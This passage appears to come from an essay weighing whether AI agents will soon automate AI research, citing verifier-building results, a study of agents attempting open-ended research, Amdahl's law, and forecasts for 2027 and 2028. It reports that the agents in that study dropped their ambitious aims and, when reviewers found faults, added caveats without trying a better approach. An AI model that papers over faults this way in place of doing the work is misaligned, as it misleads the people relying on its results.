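The more ambitious reply is that AI will soon do AI research itself and so remove the remaining obstacles. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI says its automated research intern arrived on schedule. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research to pursue, though only on tasks with checkable results. AI may also be able to make more tasks checkable. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an AI agent that designed its own checker reached about 70% of a human expert's quality in 5% of the time. When it started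 from the expert's best version, it still found improvements.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues tested the idea on work that is harder to check. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and spent less than half of their budget for model use. When automated reviewers found faults, the agents added caveats instead of trying a better approach.

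The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting rapid self-improvement, and it recruited collaborators who disagree. A different control program might have used the budget better with the same model. The result is good evidence that these agents lacked judgement in the summer of 2026, but it gives little indication of how long that will last.

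Even excellent automated research wouldn't remove every delay, because Amdahl's law applies here too. If a new drug takes five years of laboratory work and ten years of trials, instant laboratory work would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. Better AI research would probably help most with reliability and robot control, and much less with Medicare's payment rules or the number of miles Waymo must drive to prove that its cars prevent deaths.

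### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Narayanan and Kapoor say 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They expect models to keep improving at tasks whose results can be checked, while people spend more time deciding what to build and evaluating what gets built. In older, more specific predictions, Brooks predicted that no robot before 2028 would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. He set the same earliest date for robots that carry parcels from a van into a house, and now doubts that anyone will deploy them this decade.

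AI 2027 predicts a much bigger change, beginning in software. Its next major milestone is when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, this will happen in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The forecasters are less certain than those dates suggest, and one gives the milestone only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030.

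The Forecasting Research Institute's experts hold views closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They give an 80% chance that most of their panel will agree before 2100 that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. But the panel's forecast for reliable eight-hour software tasks was probably about four years too late, so its longer-range forecasts may also be too cautious.

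Both sides could be right about 2027, because one is forecasting what happens inside AI companies and the other what happens everywhere else. It should be easier to judge between them by the end of 2028. American executives expect AI to have raised their firms' sales per employee by 2.3% by then, a gain that would fit either view. A gain several times as large across ordinary firms outside software would be very hard to reconcile with the view that adjustment takes decades.
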